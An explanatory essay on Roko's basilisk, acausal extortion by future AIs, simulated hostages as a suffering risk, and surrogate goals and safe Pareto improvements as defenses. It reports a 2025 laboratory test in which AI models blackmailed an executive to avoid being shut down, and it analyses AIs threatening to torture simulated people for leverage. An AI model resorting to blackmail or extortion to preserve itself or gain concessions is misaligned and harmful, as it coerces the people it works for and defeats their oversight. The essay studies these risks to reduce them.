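An AI that starts out using causal decision theory might rebuild itself to keep bargains and carry out threats, because others would then take its promises and threats seriously. One LessWrong commenter argued that it would have reason to do this only for deals that begin after the change. The bank employee was in a similar position, because she resolved to refuse threats only after the AI had scanned her brain. So for the basilisk's threat to work, the AI would have to care from the beginning about its influence on earlier predictions, and nobody knows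 whether a superintelligence would.

### An empty threat is cheaper

Suppose that the AI does reason as Bob does. It would still prefer people to believe in the punishment without having to inflict it.

If 1,000 people read Roko's argument, ten of them gave money out of fear, and none of the 1,000 could tell whether the AI would really punish anyone, the AI would have received ten donations whether or not it went on to torture the other 990. Torturing them would use resources without bringing in any more donations.

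Five of those ten might instead have understood the AI so well that they would have kept their money if its threat had been empty. In that case, its willingness to punish people gained it five donations. It might consider them worth 990 tortures, because torturing simulated people may take little computing power. The threat therefore gives the AI a motive to hurt people only if somebody's fear depends on whether the AI would actually do it. General anxiety about future AIs gives it no such motive, because it benefits from that anxiety whether or not it would torture anyone.

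Yudkowsky thinks that nobody on Earth, including him, knows enough to put themselves in Alice's position even if they tried. The LessWrong moderator Raemon makes the same point in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, saying he would want at least a planet-sized brain before simulating an AI that might try to blackmail him. Vaguely imagining a future AI does not amount to simulating it.

The best objection to the basilisk is that people can't predict a future AI well enough for its decision to affect their predictions. It works against both kinds of AI, because a causal AI wouldn't punish anyone anyway, and a policy-based AI would do so only if its decision affected those predictions.

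A reader of Raemon's post asked why the AI wouldn't go ahead with the torture if it made others even slightly more likely to cooperate. It might, but only if its actual decision makes the difference, rather than people's guesses about it. When someone asked Soares a similar question, whether a superintelligence could really push the relevant probability below something like one in 10^24, he reportedly replied, "Flatly: yes." That seems too confident when so much about the subject is unsettled, but the argument doesn't need a probability that small.

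### Would a benevolent AI torture anyone?

Roko's AI is supposed to act on humanity's considered wishes, and most people don't want anyone to be tortured for not giving away their whole salary. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as saying the probability that a friendly AI would do this is about zero.

Roko could reply that the AI might accept a terrible means to a very good end. More than 150,000 people die every day. If an AI could prevent most of those deaths, a strict utilitarian might think it right to torture a few hundred people if that made the AI arrive a week earlier. Calling the AI "friendly" doesn't settle whether humanity's considered wishes would be utilitarian in this sense, which is a real question in moral philosophy.

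But a utilitarian could justify the torture only if it achieved something. By the time the AI exists, the people it came too late to save are already dead, so torturing non-donors would be justified only if the AI's actual willingness to do it had made the AI arrive sooner. The previous objection gives good reason to think it wouldn't have. If the non-donors were dead too, the AI would have to create new people to make them suffer.

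Yudkowsky added that if he expected a design to behave this way, he would build a different AI. In the example, Alice couldn't do that because she is certain that Bob will exist. The people who might build Roko's AI can decide what it will be like, so if they foresee that a design would torture them, they have an excellent reason to change it. Roko recommended the same thing.

### A restatement without the benevolent AI

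The objection from benevolence fails if the AI isn't benevolent. On 26 April 2026, the LessWrong user Horosphere posted an argument that the basilisk may work on humans. Readers voted it down to −8 points, but it answers the usual objections in more detail than most discussions do.

Horosphere's AI can have almost any goal that its existence helps to achieve. It reasons that people who expect it to punish them for not helping are more likely to help, so AIs that adopt this policy will exist in a larger share of possible worlds. It might search the internet for people who had thought about the threat and defied it, or simulate typical minds having the same thoughts, and then torture the simulations.

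Horosphere answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that people need to model only the part of its mind that decides whether to punish. Horosphere says the argument for punishing is short enough for a human to follow. In an earlier discussion, Horosphere compared this with chess, where someone who knows little more than the rules can predict that a powerful program will usually give up a pawn before a queen.

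People can check that prediction against a huge number of games, but there is no record of how superintelligences treat those who failed to help them. The AI might also reason beyond the short argument, first concluding that it should punish, then noticing that punishing gains it nothing and dropping the idea. Horosphere considers a version of this objection and answers that if the AI can discard the argument, the human was wrong to think it sound. That is true, but it supports the objection, because the human can't find out which arguments the AI would discard.

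Horosphere also suggests that the AI could save resources by carrying out the threat in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of possible worlds. But if it did so in one world in a million, a target who understood this would have a millionth as much to fear.

#### Which AI should a frightened person obey?

Another LessWrong user, Interstice, pointed out that the many possible future AIs could have different goals. One might torture people who didn't help create it, while a rival might torture those who helped create the first. Making one AI more likely to exist makes others less likely.

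The two versions of the basilisk conflict, so someone who did what one AI wanted would often be working against the other. Roko's AI wants people to pay for work that makes AI safe, while Horosphere concluded that a rational person who had already thought deeply about the threat would try to speed up AI progress.

Horosphere replies that the simple basilisk is the best-known version, so people and AIs are more likely to converge on it than on an AI that punishes those who obeyed. Horosphere also expects superintelligences to cooperate well and thinks they might agree on one policy toward humans. The first reply has some merit, since there is no reason for opposite possibilities to balance exactly. But the simple basilisk's fame in 2026 has little to do with which AI people eventually build. And if AIs have opposed goals, it is hard to see why they would agree to reward the same human actions.

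The objection doesn't depend on any decision theory. The target has a reason to comply only if she can say what the threatener wants and thinks that complying protects her from more harm than it exposes her to. She currently has almost no evidence for either judgment.

Some writers hope that superintelligences would refuse to extort anyone. Raemon's post discusses an argument by Andrew Critch, who expects that civilizations too far apart to communicate would rarely simulate one another, because simulation takes a lot of computation. They would do better to reason about which norms most civilizations would accept, much as moral philosophers do. One such norm might be a rule against extortion. Horosphere worries that the AIs might exclude humans from such an agreement, as humans exclude the animals they eat. Raemon says the topic isn't settled, so this hope is weaker than the objections about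 what people can know.

#### Does every objection have to be perfect?

Horosphere notes that LessWrong users agree that the threat fails but disagree about why, and that none of their objections amounts to a proof. Even without a proof, the threat can still be very unlikely to work, because it requires four things to be true. The AI must care about its influence on past predictions, a human must be able to predict it well enough to give it a motive, she must be able to tell what it wants, and it must not be better off leaving her alone for some other reason. If, for illustration, each of these had a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be one in 10,000.

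The post also argues that even a 0.1% chance of sufficiently painful torture should outweigh everything else. Someone who accepts this faces the same problem with many other threats, some of them contradictory, that also have a small chance of being real. Horosphere denies that the basilisk is a Pascal's mugging, on the grounds that many people expect a superintelligence to exist on this planet, perhaps within decades. But even if a superintelligence is likely to exist, that doesn't make it likely to torture people for what they did before it existed.

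### A version without blackmail

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another forum post, presents a version of the argument without blackmail to try to avoid the difficulties blackmail raises. You ask yourself whether to do everything you can to bring about a simulation of someone who is asking this same question and who will suffer horribly if he answers no. If you answer no, you may turn out to be that person, in a simulation made by someone who answered yes. Answering yes therefore seems safer.

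The post then argues that you probably are in such a simulation. Suppose that one person in 10,000 ever asks this question in the ordinary world, while nearly everyone asks it in a world full of these simulations. Under the self-sampling assumption, you are about 10,000 times more likely to ask it in the simulation-filled world. If you initially gave that world one chance in a million, you should now give it about 1%.

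The calculation depends on the choice of reference class, as it did when Dave wondered whether the AI had invented him, so it is weak support for such a demanding conclusion. If the class is everyone who exists, the factor is 10,000. If it is only people who are asking this question, everyone in the class asks it in both worlds, so asking it is no evidence of which world you are in. The post's author expressed a similar doubt in the comments after reading Armstrong on the subject.

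A more serious difficulty is that if everyone who considered the question said no, nobody would build the simulations or have anything to fear. The author admits this by describing the bad outcome as being the only person to say no. A person who says yes to protect himself helps create the danger and also agrees to the torture of somebody very like him.

Commenters added that he should ask what else he could do with the same resources, since doing "everything I can" would take an enormous amount of them. They also pointed out that, as with Pascal's wager, a simulator might punish him for many other things. One proposed using Nelson's scheme against the threat, by promising to create AIs that would punish any AI that tortured simulated people. The post's author replied that this would mean creating intelligent beings in order to punish them, which is what people object to in the basilisk.

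### The deleted post

Roko mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute had been so worried by the idea that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in an angry comment written partly in capital letters. He wrote that thinking in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail you is the only thing that gives them a motive to do it. He then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years.

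Outsiders took this to mean that LessWrong accepted Roko's argument. An anonymous editor made this claim on RationalWiki, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and described LessWrong users as believers. The ban gave users little opportunity to correct this. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, commenters had promptly rejected Roko's main points in 2010, and the *Slate* article never established how many people believed them. The LessWrong user Gwern reported that only a few took the idea very seriously.

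Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right about an AI that followed humanity's considered wishes. He was shocked that someone could believe he had found an idea that would make AIs torture those who thought of it, and then immediately publish it. He also feared that some variant nobody had yet considered might work. He thought readers gained nothing from seeing the idea, so he saw no reason to leave it up, however small the risk. He called his outburst foolish, and RationalWiki's article quotes him as saying that removing the post was "a huge mistake".

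Yudkowsky's account is believable, but the outsiders' mistake was understandable. In his original comment, he said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive to do "extremely evil things", and he didn't say that Roko's scenario was wrong. The principle behind the deletion was also reasonable, because someone who sincerely thinks that an idea can harm whoever reads it shouldn't post it on a public forum. But shouting at Roko and then banning the subject gave it far more attention than it would otherwise have received.

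A famous failure to suppress a dangerous idea is poor evidence of how often suppression works, because, as one commenter on *A few misconceptions* pointed out, nobody hears about the cases in which it succeeds.

The ban has since ended, and the idea has spread well beyond the forum. The Conversation credits it with bringing together the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the musician Grimes. The scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* discusses the idea as a form of implicit religion.

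### People who are afraid of it

Few people accept the argument, but it badly frightens some people. Raemon wrote that about once a month, LessWrong's moderators see a new user worried about the basilisk or something like it. Other users explain why the threat doesn't work, but the newcomer thinks of a special case the explanation didn't cover and stays afraid.

Raemon's impression is that these people are often caught in a loop of anxiety that further argument sustains. Their fear is hard to argue away because they also fear that they have misunderstood the reassurance. Yudkowsky may have made this worse by saying that he knew of other obstacles to the basilisk but wouldn't describe them, in case somebody found a way around them. Horosphere wonders in a post whether Yudkowsky has further arguments or only wants to reassure people.

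One reader told Raemon that he had been thinking about acausal extortion for around ten months and felt stuck. He mainly worried that he had already thought about it in too much detail. Raemon had included Critch's argument partly as a comfort, but it had made the reader somewhat more afraid. The objection that nobody can model a superintelligence should help here, because imagining an AI's general character for ten months does not bring anyone closer to having its source code.

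Raemon recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and finding something else interesting to think about. For people who can't stop thinking about the threat, he suggests a therapist, or a psychiatrist who can check for anxiety or depression. He guesses that a medical problem plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last longer than a month. A commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it. Raemon calls his advice a first guess because he had not watched anyone recover from the fear, but he knows roughly a hundred people who take the theory of acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion.

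Raemon also argues against thinking about the threat, because the worry is wasted if the threat isn't real, and detailed thought would probably increase the danger if it is. This is good advice for someone in distress, but a frightened person may notice that it isn't evidence that the threat is empty. A stronger reassurance is that an AI would gain nothing by carrying out a threat against someone who can't tell whether it would.

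The fear can also affect what people do. Horosphere told a critic that even if they could help make AI safe, "I wouldn't because of the basilisk." A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* doubted that the idea had changed anyone's investments. But he had met two people, with no connection to each other or to Roko's argument, who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely.

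One commenter on Raemon's post agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries about what happens once powerful AIs exist. The best objection to the basilisk is that humans can't predict a superintelligence well enough to give it a reason to punish them. Two superintelligences might be able to predict each other that well, and either might care what happened to simulated people.

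## Simulated hostages in the analysis of suffering risks

Two superintelligences that could predict each other would have something to bargain over if one cared about simulated people and the other had the hardware to hurt them. Bostrom raised the idea of simulated hostages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose eighth chapter includes mind crime among the ways a very capable AI could bring disaster. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for an online reading group, his leading example is an AI that simulates human beings to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. He also mentions two other motives, which are blackmail and making creatures outside the simulation unsure where they are. Blackmail works on someone who cares about the victims, as the bank employee might, while the uncertainty also works on someone who doesn't, such as Dr. Evil.

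*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2020) uses "mind crime" for computations that are wrong in themselves, whatever their effects on the outside world. Hostage-taking is an unusual mind crime because the hostage-taker tortures simulated people only for the sake of an effect outside the simulation. One member of the reading group objected that mind crime doesn't belong among Bostrom's "malignant" failures, which leave humanity no second chance, because it doesn't stop real people from living their lives and could easily happen twice. The objection is reasonable when an AI mistreats simulated people for research, but a blackmailer who succeeds gains power outside the computer, and with enough of it could also deprive humanity of a second chance.

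Bostrom and colleagues worry that people might tolerate the abuse of digital minds because such minds can run inside a processor, with no face or voice to show distress. Some might be so unlike humans that nobody knows what would hurt them. A hostage-taker, though, gains nothing from victims whose pain the target doesn't recognize, so it would choose minds whose suffering is hard to doubt, most obviously simulated humans.

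Bostrom and Shulman consider a future society in which much of the population is digital. A hostage-taker there could steal a copy of a person who already runs on a computer, without having to work out how to simulate anyone. They point out that software piracy could then amount to kidnapping. Dave had good reason to doubt that an AI could copy him through a text terminal, but the family of a digital person whose files a thief had copied would have no such reason to doubt the threat. The thief could also experiment on the stolen copy to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy of the same person.

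### Threats among the suffering risks

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has occurred on Earth. Suffering could reach this scale because the future could hold so many minds. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 of them. If one in a trillion suffered severely, there would be ten trillion victims, many times the number of humans who have ever lived.

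Even the boxed AI's threat might fall short of this standard. It comes to 3 billion years of torture, but the suffering on Earth so far includes the suffering caused by every war, famine and disease, as well as that of animals. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012 alone. Hostage-taking becomes a suffering risk when the threatener has far more computing power than one laboratory could supply.

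Researchers commonly sort these risks by where the suffering comes from. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses three categories, which go back to the researcher Tobias Baumann. The examples and remedies in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of risk | Source of the suffering | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | A side effect of pursuing some other goal | An AI builds worker programs that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to steer them | A painless design that works as well |
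| Agential | Someone intends it | An AI tortures simulated people after its target refuses to pay | Removing the reason to hurt them |
| Natural | No agent brings it about | Wild animals starve on a planet that nobody looks after | Someone willing to intervene |

An executed threat is agential even if the threatener feels no malice, because the threatener chooses the harm for being something the target hates. This weakens a common reason for optimism, which Sotala and Gloor discuss through a writer named West's argument that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". In this argument, farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because it is a cheap way to produce meat, so the cruelty would end if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Better technology can't remove a hostage's suffering in the same way, because that suffering is the source of the threatener's leverage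 rather than a by-product.

A threatener would also use technology to make the suffering worse. An AI that is indifferent to its worker programs has no reason to cause more pain than the work requires, but one that takes hostages has a reason to cause as much pain as possible per unit of computing power, provided the target still believes the threat. Suppose a worker program is in pain for 1% of its running time, at a tenth of the greatest possible intensity, while a hostage suffers constantly at full intensity. The hostage then suffers a thousand times as much with the same amount of computing power.

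But a hostage-taker hurts people mainly when its threats fail, whereas the workers would suffer every day. With these invented figures, threats would cause more suffering overall only if threateners used more than a thousandth as much computing power for torture as indifferent AIs used for their workers. Whether threats are the largest suffering risk therefore depends on how often threateners carry them out, as well as on how intense the harm is.

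### Why anyone would carry out a threat

Carrying out a threat is a loss for both sides, so two parties who knew everything about each other should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Political scientists have tried to explain why wars happen despite the same reasoning, and Jesse Clifton and other researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have borrowed their explanations.

One explanation is that each side knows things the other doesn't. Suppose an AI has visibly bound itself to torture simulated people unless a city pays a fixed price. The city would pay up to some limit, but the AI knows only that the limit is between nothing and $10 million, and it considers every amount equally likely. The city can't credibly announce its limit, because a city willing to pay $9 million has reason to say it would pay only $1 million.

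A larger ransom brings in more if the city pays but makes a refusal more likely. If the AI asks for *d* million dollars and torturing the victims would cost it *c* million, its average gain in millions is *d*(1 − *d*/10) − *c* × *d*/10. This gain is greatest when *d* = (10 − *c*)/2.

| Cost of the torture to the AI | Its best price | Chance that the city refuses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
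| $8 million | $1 million | 10% | $0.1 million |
| $4 million | $3 million | 30% | $0.9 million |
| Almost nothing | $5 million | 50% | $2.5 million |

When torture takes almost no resources, the AI ends up torturing its victims half the time, even though neither side has made a mistake. If it knew the most the city would give up, it would demand slightly less and never have to hurt anyone. The fewer resources torture takes, the less the AI risks by making a high demand, and torturing simulated victims may take very few.

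Refusing threats is also less likely to deter them when the harm is cheap to inflict. Suppose half of all cities refuse every demand on principle and the AI can't tell which ones. If the torture costs $4 million, the AI loses money on the average threat, so it makes no threats. If the torture costs almost nothing, the AI still gains $1.25 million per threat on average, and it tortures people after three quarters of its threats.

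The target may also mistake a real threat for a bluff. Suppose the city thinks the torture would be as bad as losing $10 million, and the ransom is $1 million. It should pay only if it thinks the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If 19 out of 20 such messages come from bluffers, it should refuse them all, and the one sender who isn't bluffing then tortures the victims.

A threatener who intends to carry out the threat therefore needs a way to distinguish themselves from bluffers. Saad (2023) suggests in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* that manipulative agents might use simulations to make their threats credible. If they did so by torturing some of the hostages, those hostages would suffer even if the target later gave in. Saad also describes a use of simulations that needs no separate hostages. Whoever controls a population of digital minds could move the uncooperative or unproductive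 ones into unpleasant simulations to give all of them a reason to obey.

Either side may misjudge the other's resolve. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of rival military powers that overestimate their own strength and end up in a war worse than either expected. They suggest that such overconfidence may have a purpose, since a rival that sincerely expects to win is honestly signaling that it will fight. An AI extortionist could gain in the same way from believing that its targets always give in, but the belief would stop helping it once a target refused.

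The sides may also make incompatible commitments if each races to commit first. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to make binding commitments easier. Two parties who distrust each other might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, to rule out extortion between them. But an extortionist could use the same technology to hand its threat to an enforcer that nobody could call off.

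A treaty bot also requires some technical equality. If the parties build it together, the more capable one might hide a flaw that the other can't find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one inspect it, but this fails if the less capable party can't build a good enough bot. They are also more confident that AI would help enforce an agreement than that it would help parties reach one.

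### Does caring about people make an AI easier to extort?

Suppose one AI, the guardian, governs a solar system and wants all conscious beings to have good lives. A rival AI governs another and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The rival can threaten to torture simulated people unless the guardian gives up a planet. The guardian can't make the same threat, because the rival doesn't care what happens to simulated people. Giving an AI good values therefore seems to also give its enemies a reason to torture. Sotala and Gloor mention the extortion of agents that care about reducing suffering as one reason to think astronomical suffering is more likely.

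One objection is that every goal can be threatened. The guardian could, for example, threaten to blow up the rival's paperclip factories. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about minds that would sacrifice themselves for a collective goal. Threats of personal punishment wouldn't deter such minds, so legal sanctions might have to target the group's goal.

The objection is correct, but the asymmetry remains because the threats have different consequences when they fail. If the rival refuses, the guardian destroys some factories and nobody has to suffer, whereas the rival tortures a great many people if the guardian refuses.

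The guardian is also easier to threaten, because the rival can create hostages on its own computers, while the guardian would have to reach the rival's factories to destroy them. A paperclip maximizer can at worst lose all the paperclips it has or could have had, but someone who cares about suffering can be threatened with more of it as long as the threatener has the computing power to create more victims. The difference would shrink if the rival hated something that was as easy to produce as simulated suffering.

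The guardian's vulnerability depends on how it values happiness and suffering. If it gives them equal weight, it will give up a planet only to prevent suffering that outweighs the happiness the planet could support. Sotala and Gloor describe a view on which no amount of happiness can make up for torture. A guardian that held this view and gave in to threats might surrender its whole solar system to save one hostage, if doing so led to no torture elsewhere.

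None of this is a good argument for building an AI that doesn't care about people. Such an AI might kill everyone, or fill its factories with suffering workers because it had no reason not to. It could also take hostages itself, since humans care about simulated people even if it doesn't. An AI can care about people without giving in to threats against them. But as the example of the cities showed, a policy of refusal deters fewer threateners when the harm takes few resources to inflict.

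### How likely is it?

Hostage-taking on an astronomical scale, like the threat to the bank employee, requires that simulated people can suffer and that the threatener carries out its threats. It also requires enormous computing power and another party that cares about the victims and has something the threatener wants. The threatener must expect enough of its threats to succeed to make them worthwhile.

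Extortion requires another party, which rules it out in some futures. Sotala and Gloor discuss a superintelligence that becomes a "singleton", the only decision-maker at the highest level of the world. A singleton would have nobody of comparable power to extort unless it met another civilization.

The technology to simulate a human brain is far away. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't by itself show how the brain behaves. Simulating people's outward behavior has progressed faster. Saad cites a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues that placed 25 characters driven by ChatGPT in a virtual social setting. In 2024 Park and colleagues used interviews with about 1,000 people to build programs that predicted their answers to survey questions. These programs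 imitate what people say without reproducing their mental processes. Saad thinks it unclear whether machine learning systems of this kind could be conscious, but a bluffer could use a convincing imitation even if it felt nothing.

AI models have already resorted to ordinary blackmail in laboratory tests. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, given access to a fictional company's email, often threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he called off a plan to shut them down. The models had learned of the affair from the emails, and their threats involved no simulated victims. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. The tests are evidence that a model can come up with extortion without anyone suggesting it, but they provide little evidence about whether a much more capable AI would find hostages worthwhile.

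Saad gives some of the few relevant published probabilities. He is more than 90% confident that, barring a near-term catastrophe or strict regulation, people will run thousands of large social simulations within a century, each modeling at least tens of thousands of minds. He gives only about a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible, assuming nothing halts technological progress. If they do, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that people will intentionally run them in large numbers. Under that assumption, the last two estimates together imply about a 36% chance that people will intentionally run many such simulations.

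That probability covers only whether the ingredients will exist, not whether anyone will use them as hostages. Saad lists threats alongside research, entertainment, economic exploitation and sadism as ways in which simulations could cause a catastrophe, and says that no specific scenario strikes him as especially likely. His threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than the one for a suffering risk, since harm to millions of people is enough. He thinks less severe catastrophes are more likely.

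Sotala and Gloor claim that suffering risks are about as probable as human extinction. The claim covers suffering risks of every kind, so it isn't an estimate for simulated hostages alone. When they made it, they worked at the Foundational Research Institute, an organization devoted to reducing suffering that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. They consider the objection that people want the future to go well and nobody wants it to go badly for its own sake, so very good outcomes should be more likely than very bad ones. Threats are a partial exception, because they give someone who doesn't value suffering a reason to produce it, though only if there is a target who might give in.

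The psychologist Steven Pinker is more dismissive of AI disasters in general. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, he argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that people who expect a superintelligence to seize power are projecting the psychology of aggressive males onto intelligence. He says an evil genius could build murderous robots on purpose, but would need loyal and competent accomplices, perfect secrecy and a lot of luck. Pinker thinks we have more pressing worries.

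His first argument does little to rule out hostage-taking, since an AI with almost any goal could find extortion useful without wanting to hurt or dominate anyone. Accomplices would also be easier to find because, as Bostrom and Shulman note, an AI with the right kind of goals could copy itself into a population that shares them. His point about multiplying probabilities is stronger. Hostage-taking requires every condition to hold, and for most of them nobody has an estimate that deserves much confidence.

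It is therefore reasonable to leave simulated hostages out of a ranking of the most probable AI disasters. But Sotala and Gloor's case for studying suffering risks also depends on how severe the outcome would be and whether anyone can do something about it. Few outcomes could be worse than hostage-taking between superintelligences. The most specific proposal for addressing it is to give an AI an extra goal, so that threateners target that goal instead of people.

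## Giving threats a harmless target: surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threateners will target it instead of something that matters. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. So Alice makes herself dread something meaningless, the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across, as much as she dreads death. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she will be horrified but still alive.

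According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

The guardian AI, which cares about simulated people, could use the same trick against the rival that wants paperclips. Suppose the rival makes 100 threats to torture simulated people, each time demanding something worth 5 to both sides. The guardian gives in 90 times. The rival carries out the other 10 threats, and each time the guardian loses 100 and the rival loses 2 in computing time. The table compares this with two cases in which the guardian has a surrogate goal and the rival threatens that instead.

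| | Threats of torture | Threats to the surrogate goal, guardian pays 90 times | Threats to the surrogate goal, guardian pays 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom the rival collects | 450 | 450 | 50 |
| Rival's cost of carrying out threats | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| Rival's net income | 430 | 430 | −130 |
| Real harm from carried-out threats | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Guardian's real loss, including ransom | 1,450 | 450 | 50 |

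If the guardian pays as often as before, the rival earns 430 either way, so it has no reason to object to the new goal. The guardian still loses 450 in ransom. Surrogate goals don't stop extortion, though Baumann notes that an agent can combine them with other defenses.

The guardian has to give in to the new threat exactly as often as it would to the old one, even though refusing would now do no real harm. The last column looks even better for the guardian, but a rival that expected the guardian to refuse more often would go back to threatening torture, which earns the rival 430.

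### What the new goal has to be like

A platinum sphere of that size would weigh about 880 kilograms and cost tens of millions of dollars, so an AI that can torture simulated people for almost nothing wouldn't bother to make one. A better surrogate against this kind of threat might be a useless computation, such as a program that feels nothing and runs for as many steps as the torture would take. Running it would cost the AI about as much as torture, even if computers became much cheaper. Baumann recommends this kind of match because a surrogate that is as attractive to threateners as the original target today may not stay so as technology changes.

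He calls a surrogate goal "threatener-neutral" if it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. A goal that makes threats less attractive gives threateners a reason to punish the agent for adopting it by attacking what it originally cared about, while one that makes them more attractive encourages extortion. For example, if the city with the unknown limit faced an AI for which torture cost $4 million, and adopted a surrogate that cost almost nothing to attack, the city's average payment per threat would rise from $2.1 million to $2.5 million.

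The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder", one death threat would threaten both goals. Even with the sphere, Bob might raise the stakes by threatening both to make it and to kill her. Baumann suggests treating larger spheres as worse, so that a threatener who wants a bigger threat can make a bigger sphere. Against an AI that can always add more victims, the useless computation would have to become worse the longer it ran.

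When nobody is making threats, the new goal shouldn't affect what the agent does. A guardian that hated useless computation in general might spend its time shutting down badly written software. Baumann suggests choosing something that almost never occurs by itself, or making the agent mind it only when someone does it to carry out a threat. The second option requires the agent to tell threats from honest trades, a problem that an agent that refuses all threats also faces.

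Finally, the threatener must believe that the goal is real. Once Alice dreads the sphere, she has a good reason to keep that secret, so Baumann suggests that she announce the change before making it. If Bob doesn't believe her, he will threaten her life and she will respond as she would have without the goal, so she is no worse off.

Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that making a surrogate goal believable conflicts with keeping it harmless. People learn what others value mainly by watching what they do. Bob can tell that Alice wants to live because she looks both ways before crossing the street, but she does nothing that would show him she wants to prevent platinum spheres. She could spend money campaigning against them, but that would be a waste. An AI might avoid this conflict if others could inspect its goals directly.

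Yudkowsky doubted that an agent could keep such a goal. Once Alice truly dreads the sphere, she has the same reason to guard against threats to make it as she once had to guard against death threats, so she might adopt a surrogate for the surrogate or remove the dread altogether. Baumann replies that she could commit to not changing her values, for instance by caring about keeping them. He adds that an agent following updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its values, because it would treat threats to make the sphere as seriously as death threats as the best policy for staying alive.

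Baumann also considers a surrogate that the agent would secretly welcome. If the guardian responded to threats to create happy people exactly as it responds to threats of torture, carrying out a failed threat would produce happy people. He calls this variant brittle, and the condition that the guardian give in as often as before is harder to meet.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalize surrogate goals to cases where people appoint representatives to bargain for them. They ask whether the people can make a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to their representatives' instructions that is certain to leave nobody worse off, even if they can't predict how the bargaining will go.

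In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give it up. The commissions could send an army or only a political leader, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Both send armies | Both send only leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each (war) | 1 each |
| One demands it, the other yields | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
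| Both yield | 1 each | 1 each |

If only one country raises an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so by default both raise one. The parliaments can do better by telling their commissions to send only leaders and rewarding the commissions as if a clash between leaders were as bad as war. Each commission then faces the same payoffs as before, so it should demand the desert just as often. When both demand it, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3.

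This assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions would clash. If each demanded the desert a quarter of the time, they would clash one time in 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The gain would be larger if they demanded it more often.

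Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, because Aliceland would get −5 if it sent only its leader and Bobbesia sent an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine representatives bound by instructions that both sides can read, such as "If your instructions match mine, play the changed game; otherwise send the army." *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments the other side can verify afterward.

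In the desert example both sides change their instructions, whereas Alice adopts a surrogate goal alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that one side can sometimes make a safe improvement by itself. A player who can commit itself this way could try to get more instead, but they warn that others may retaliate. In some experiments, one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People in these experiments often split the money equally.

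They also prove that finding such improvements is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large game. Finding them becomes much easier if the representatives can bargain with meaningless tokens, which the people they represent then translate into real outcomes.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether each side would choose such an arrangement if it did have beliefs about what the other would do. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. A "renegotiation" program first works out what would happen if both sides bargained as normal. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they adopt the improvement. Otherwise, they bargain as normal.

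In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for two people. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. If each assistant insists on its own person's favorite slot, they can still settle on slot 3 by renegotiating.

### Which improvement?

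Other outcomes besides slot 3 would also be better for both than no meeting. The first assistant could propose slot 1 as the fallback and the second could propose slot 2, and they would disagree again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. The guardian and the rival could likewise disagree about which harmless event should replace torture.

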